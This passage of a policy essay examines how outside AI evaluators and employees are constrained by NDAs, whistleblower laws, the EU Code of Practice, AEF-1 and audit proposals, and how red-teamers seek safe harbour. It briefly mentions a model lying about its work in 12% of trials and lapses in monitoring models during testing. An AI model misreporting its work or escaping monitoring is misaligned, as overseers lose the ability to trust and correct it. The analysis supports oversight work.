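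OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports Aschenbrenner's claims that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, and that OpenAI told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. In both cases the employer alone held most of the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a rule fairly or used the rule as a pretext. Remaining staff may be cautious either way.

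### What happened afterwards

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November.

The lawmakers also wrote, citing the *New York Times*, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not mention the warning in an August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The warning also fell outside the seven days in July that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood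 to examine, so the investigators could have followed their instructions and never learned of it unless an employee told them.

OpenAI kept working with METR and in November made it an embedded assessor. The new programme's rules on employee discussions partly meet the researchers' request for clarity, since they would have given someone in Korbak's position written permission to cite. But they do little for an employee whose manager does not want the conversation.

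### Which laws override a duty of secrecy

A whistleblower law can make part of a confidentiality agreement unenforceable, but usually only for certain people, certain recipients and certain subjects.

| Law | Who may speak | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to fix the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself |
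| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Any individual | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (2011) | Any individual | SEC staff | A possible violation of securities law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | The government, or people inside the company | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law |

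Of the three existing laws, only SB 53 was written for AI developers. It forbids them to make or enforce contracts that block the listed disclosures, or to punish employees for making those disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, which matters because motives are hard to establish.

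The protection has a high threshold, however. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who knew that a model lied about its work in 12% of trials would struggle to show that much danger. The protection also leaves out engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, though they may be the first to notice that someone has switched off a monitoring system.

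The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity from trade secret claims to anyone who confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to a government official. The immunity does not expressly cover breach of contract, so a developer might still sue on that ground. Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to impede a report to the SEC. The commission has applied it to a private company, Monolith Resources, and in 2024 it fined JPMorgan's brokerage business $18 million over agreements with clients rather than employees. A developer that told investors a model had passed safety tests it had failed could be violating securities law, but an honest developer with a dangerous model might not be violating any law.

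The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address that gap by protecting people who report a danger even if it breaks no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment stronger because it includes contractors. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions.

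None of these laws would clearly have protected Korbak for talking to METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). There is a good argument for his view, since any group can call itself a safety organisation and a broad right to share secrets with such groups would be easy to abuse. But the argument is much weaker for an evaluator that the developer has invited in and bound to secrecy. A law could protect good-faith disclosures to those evaluators without allowing employees to send trade secrets to anyone.

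### Are evaluators protected too?

Outside evaluators have some protection when they report to the government, but less than employees have. The two existing federal rules apply to any individual, so a member of METR's or Apollo's staff could use them to report a suspected violation even if the testing contract did not expressly permit it. Neither rule lets them publish a finding. The Defend Trade Secrets Act might not protect the organisation that signed the contract, because it grants immunity to an "individual".

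SB 53's protection against retaliation covers only the developer's employees. California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed the risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The defence bill amendment could provide some of that coverage at federal level, depending on how Congress defines a contractor. A definition limited to people the developer pays would leave out METR's staff.

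European law is broader. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers self-employed workers and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it sometimes protects public disclosure. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act itself. To be protected, an evaluator would still need to report a breach of EU law, not merely a worrying result, and an unpaid evaluator might have to argue that it counts as a contractor or supplier.

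Even a law that explicitly covered evaluators would need remedies designed for them. Whistleblower laws mainly protect jobs, with reinstatement and back pay for people whose employers unlawfully dismiss them. A developer could punish METR by declining to give it access to the next model. The equivalent of reinstatement would be restoring that access, but American whistleblower laws do not give evaluators a right to it.

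## Standards and laws that set the terms of outside testing

Whistleblower laws override a few contract terms, but most of what an evaluator may publish still depends on what it can negotiate. Even the same two parties can agree to different terms within weeks. Anthropic could veto the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but in METR's next review, 16 days later, it could only redact non-public information.

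An evaluator that negotiates alone has little leverage, because the developer can go elsewhere. If ten evaluators could do the work and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing a consent clause, the developer still has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that will accept it. Contract research organisations weakened academic investigators' leverage in the same way before the medical journal editors adopted a common rule. Evaluators are less interchangeable than this example assumes, since a developer that wants a credible report may need a well-known evaluator, but the developer can also do without a report.

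*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that safety claims rely entirely on "company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This overstates the case, because government institutes test some models and anyone can test a released one, but it is nearly true of private testing that needs inside access. The White House Accord's loose pledge to partner with outside evaluators did not change that. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation rule.

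### AEF-1: part minimum, part disclosure

If all ten evaluators insisted on the same terms, the developer would have to accept them or go without outside testing. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, took a step towards shared terms in December 2025 with AEF-1, its *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write it, and all three organisations were early adopters. METR completed the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

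Only some of AEF-1's conditions are minimums that an evaluator must meet to pass. Others allow a conflict of interest as long as the evaluator discloses it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reviews the conditions on independence and finds several gaps.

| Relationship | Treatment under AEF-1, on Bak-Coleman's reading |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator's organisation or finances | Not allowed |
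| A competitor of the developer owns shares in the evaluator | Allowed if disclosed |
| A competitor controls the evaluator | Not expressly barred |
| A member of the testing team also works for the developer or a direct competitor | The checklist asks about it |
| A member of the team recently left the developer, or is discussing a job there | No specific question |
| A donor to the evaluator has a stake in an AI company | The stake can stay undisclosed |

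The gap on jobs has already mattered. While METR was assessing Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, since talks are not employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own list of disclosures, so METR appears to have volunteered the information. A less open evaluator could have left out the talks and still completed the checklist truthfully. Bak-Coleman also found that a contributor to the *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

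Conflicts of interest like these can suppress a finding even without a gag clause. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction that others would contest. Medical and scientific journals address this by asking about recent interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

AEF-1 could adopt the same period by adding one question. Banning everyone with such a history would be harder to justify, because few people who haven't worked for a frontier developer understand how one works.

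A competitor's stake in an assessor creates a different danger, because it gives the assessor a reason to be too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI could cite the investment to discredit a negative finding that was true. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that ground alone. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle this problem by letting an expert with ties to a competing company discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

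Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers allow for it, but doesn't remove the evaluator's dependence on access. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also questioned whether organisations with overlapping boards, industry backgrounds and donors should set standards for their own independence. These organisations have an interest in lenient rules on conflicts. Their interests are closer to the public's on publication, because an evaluator gains nothing from a clause that lets somebody else delete its results.

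### What evaluators want to be free to publish

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out its demands on publication in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and developers to narrow their NDAs. They say evaluators should be able to publish both findings and evidence, and developers should be able to redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

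This list is narrower than the contracts that followed it two months later. OpenAI's terms with Transluce and Anthropic's with METR both still covered non-public information in general. Under the letter's terms, a company could not remove information just because it was secret. It could still use intellectual property as a pretext, as it could under Apollo's terms.

The redaction process must also be "time-limited", but the letter doesn't specify a number of days. The limit applies to the process, so a deletion made before the deadline could be permanent. The signatories don't explicitly mention a notice right, but they want evaluators to be open about their access and the terms of the evaluation, which would probably cover it.

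The letter would also protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits, and assure them that their funding will continue. This addresses the threat James Kahn faced over Remune. The specific protections do not include a right to test the developer's next model, which matters more to METR than money.

One of the signatories' conditions is that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. This would exclude the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic already uses as an evaluator. Anthropic announced that work in October 2026, after the two companies had announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to meet Anthropic's own requirement of financial and operational independence, but it may still not want to upset a valuable partner.

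Publication is less prominent in other advice on these contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement cover four areas in particular: access, security and information handling, independence, and legal protection. Publication is not one of them, although the rules on information handling would largely determine what evaluators could publish. The paper warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with the company. But if the developer picks the replacement, rotation gives it a respectable reason to drop a critical evaluator.

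### Standard terms for auditors

Brundage and colleagues went further in January 2026 and proposed an auditing profession with common rules. They pointed out that readers of current assessments rarely learn whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. Their proposals include standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. The cooling-off periods would cover the recent employment that AEF-1's checklist misses.

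The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which the proposal treats as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company itself more broadly. The proposal recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

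Publishing an audit's assurance level would help readers judge how likely the auditor was to find a problem, but not how likely the developer was to block its disclosure. An AAL-2 audit whose publication the developer can veto could tell readers less than an AAL-1 audit without a veto, so an audit report should state the publication terms alongside the level.

Under the proposal, a company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not unduly influence the conclusions. The board, the executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. The proposal also calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Such a body could enforce standard contract terms,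 which would otherwise be only recommendations, by withdrawing accreditation from an auditor that signed away its right to report.

An auditor paid by the company it tests might still worry about losing the client. The Tech Policy Press article *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. Evaluators would then not be paid directly by the company they report on. But the Forum's members are the developers, so somebody else would have to decide which evaluators received grants.

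### The developers' view

In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum recommended outside assessment "where appropriate" and confidentiality agreements for assessors, but did not recommend a right to publish. It left protocols for sharing findings to future work. The Forum presented the report as a description of its members' current and emerging practices, not as a standard.

The report distinguishes three uses of outside assessors. They can confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The third kind of work is usually internal, so nobody expects a public report. How a developer labels the work can therefore determine whether findings are published, before anyone discusses a gag clause. If a biologist finds a serious danger while helping to design an internal test, the finding belongs to the developer's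 own safety process, and the public may never know that an outsider was involved.

The Frontier Model Forum has a reasonable argument for letting developers choose their assessors. Few organisations have the skill and security to do this work, their methods vary in quality, and a careless one could leak a model's secrets or raise a false alarm. These are good reasons to check an assessor's competence and security, but they do not explain why the developer should also control what a competent assessor publishes. Some members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since moved beyond the Forum's 2025 position in their agreements of autumn 2026.

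### Europe: a limit on delay after release

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating publication. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

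Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must generally have qualified independent evaluators test it. The signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. Evaluators who need commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. The signatory sends the evaluators' available reports to the Commission's AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A strict NDA could therefore keep a finding from both the AI Office and the public, unless the Office used its separate power to demand information.

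After a model's release, evaluators have much stronger rights. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing their findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, but that procedure cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk.

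For this kind of testing, the Code replaces the consent clause with a review period of about six weeks. It also gives evaluators the inside access that OpenAI's evaluators lack when they test a released model on their own. But these rights, too, begin only once the model is on sale.

Developers also choose the evaluators, using their own published criteria. Refusing to choose a critic again the next year might count as retaliation, but the developer could say that another evaluator met the criteria better. The definition of an independent evaluator is not yet settled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what requirements evaluators should meet. The Office has since presented a report on the resulting workshop. The AI Act offers a more independent route, since it lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate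 a model on its behalf. A developer would have no say over what those experts reported to the Commission, although officials must still protect trade secrets.

### American laws: publish a document, hire an auditor

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law's whistleblower rules protect some employees, but it doesn't regulate contracts with evaluators, so a developer could comply by naming METR as an evaluator while barring it from publishing anything.

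Two other provisions might still help an evaluator. A developer that redacts these documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The required description works like a notice right, except that the developer gives the notice and it covers only the developer's own documents.

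SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might be breaking the law if an evaluator privately reported that a model could help build a weapon and the developer then published a summary calling the risk negligible. But to enforce the law in such a case, California's attorney general would have to learn of the private report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Act leaves the terms of evaluators' contracts to the parties.

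Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

How much the public learns from a required audit depends on who selects the auditor and who sees the report. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, developers would have hired their own auditors and published a redacted report, and the attorney general could have requested the full text. A developer could still have looked for a lenient auditor, but it could not have withheld a negative finding from the attorney general if asked for the report.

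The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if a narrow audit and a heavily redacted report let a developer claim that it had met its legal duty. The public would then be more reassured than the evidence justified.

In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers could not replace these evaluators with more agreeable ones, and the evaluators' agency might have the power to act on their warnings. But the public might learn less from them than it does from METR, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The act would need to state what the evaluators must publish.

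The instruments also differ in who can enforce them:

| Instrument | Contract terms it rules out or limits | Terms it leaves to the parties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Developer control of the evaluator; redaction outside five areas | Length of the review period | Nobody, though an evaluator can refuse the work |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Terms that differ from a common standard | How much of the report outsiders see | A supervisory body that does not yet exist |
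| Frontier Model Forum's report | None | All of them | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | After release, a veto or a delay of more than 30 business days | Before release, consent clauses, redaction and notice rights | The AI Office, which can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None in evaluators' contracts | All of them | State authorities, over the developer's own duties |

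The Forum's letter has the best publication terms for testing before release, but no developer has to accept them. A legislature could easily fix this by requiring that any evaluation a developer cites to meet a legal duty include a notice right. Evaluators would then not have to negotiate for that right each time.

### Testers who have no contract

Many people who test AI models use ordinary accounts and accept the terms of service without negotiating. Those terms often forbid requests a tester needs to make, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon. If a tester breaks them, the developer can close the account or, in principle, sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that these risks discourage research. They asked developers for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the normal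 rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for the same work.

The second promise matters more in practice. Suing an academic would bring terrible publicity, whereas closing an account does the developer no harm and ends the research immediately. The second promise is also harder to design, because a criminal looking for dangerous information can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers, which would stop developers from choosing their own critics.

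In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI models. The office refused, largely because the obstacles they described came from AI companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

Speakers at the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for safe harbours. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, so careless testers would remain liable for harm.

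Developers have given outside testers only partial protection. Signatories of the EU Code have promised not to retaliate against independent external evaluators, whether by suing them or closing their accounts, but the promise may not cover testers whom no developer has selected for access. Bug bounties authorise some attacks, usually within a fixed scope, and some bounties, such as OpenAI's 2026 bounty for biological risks, require confidentiality.
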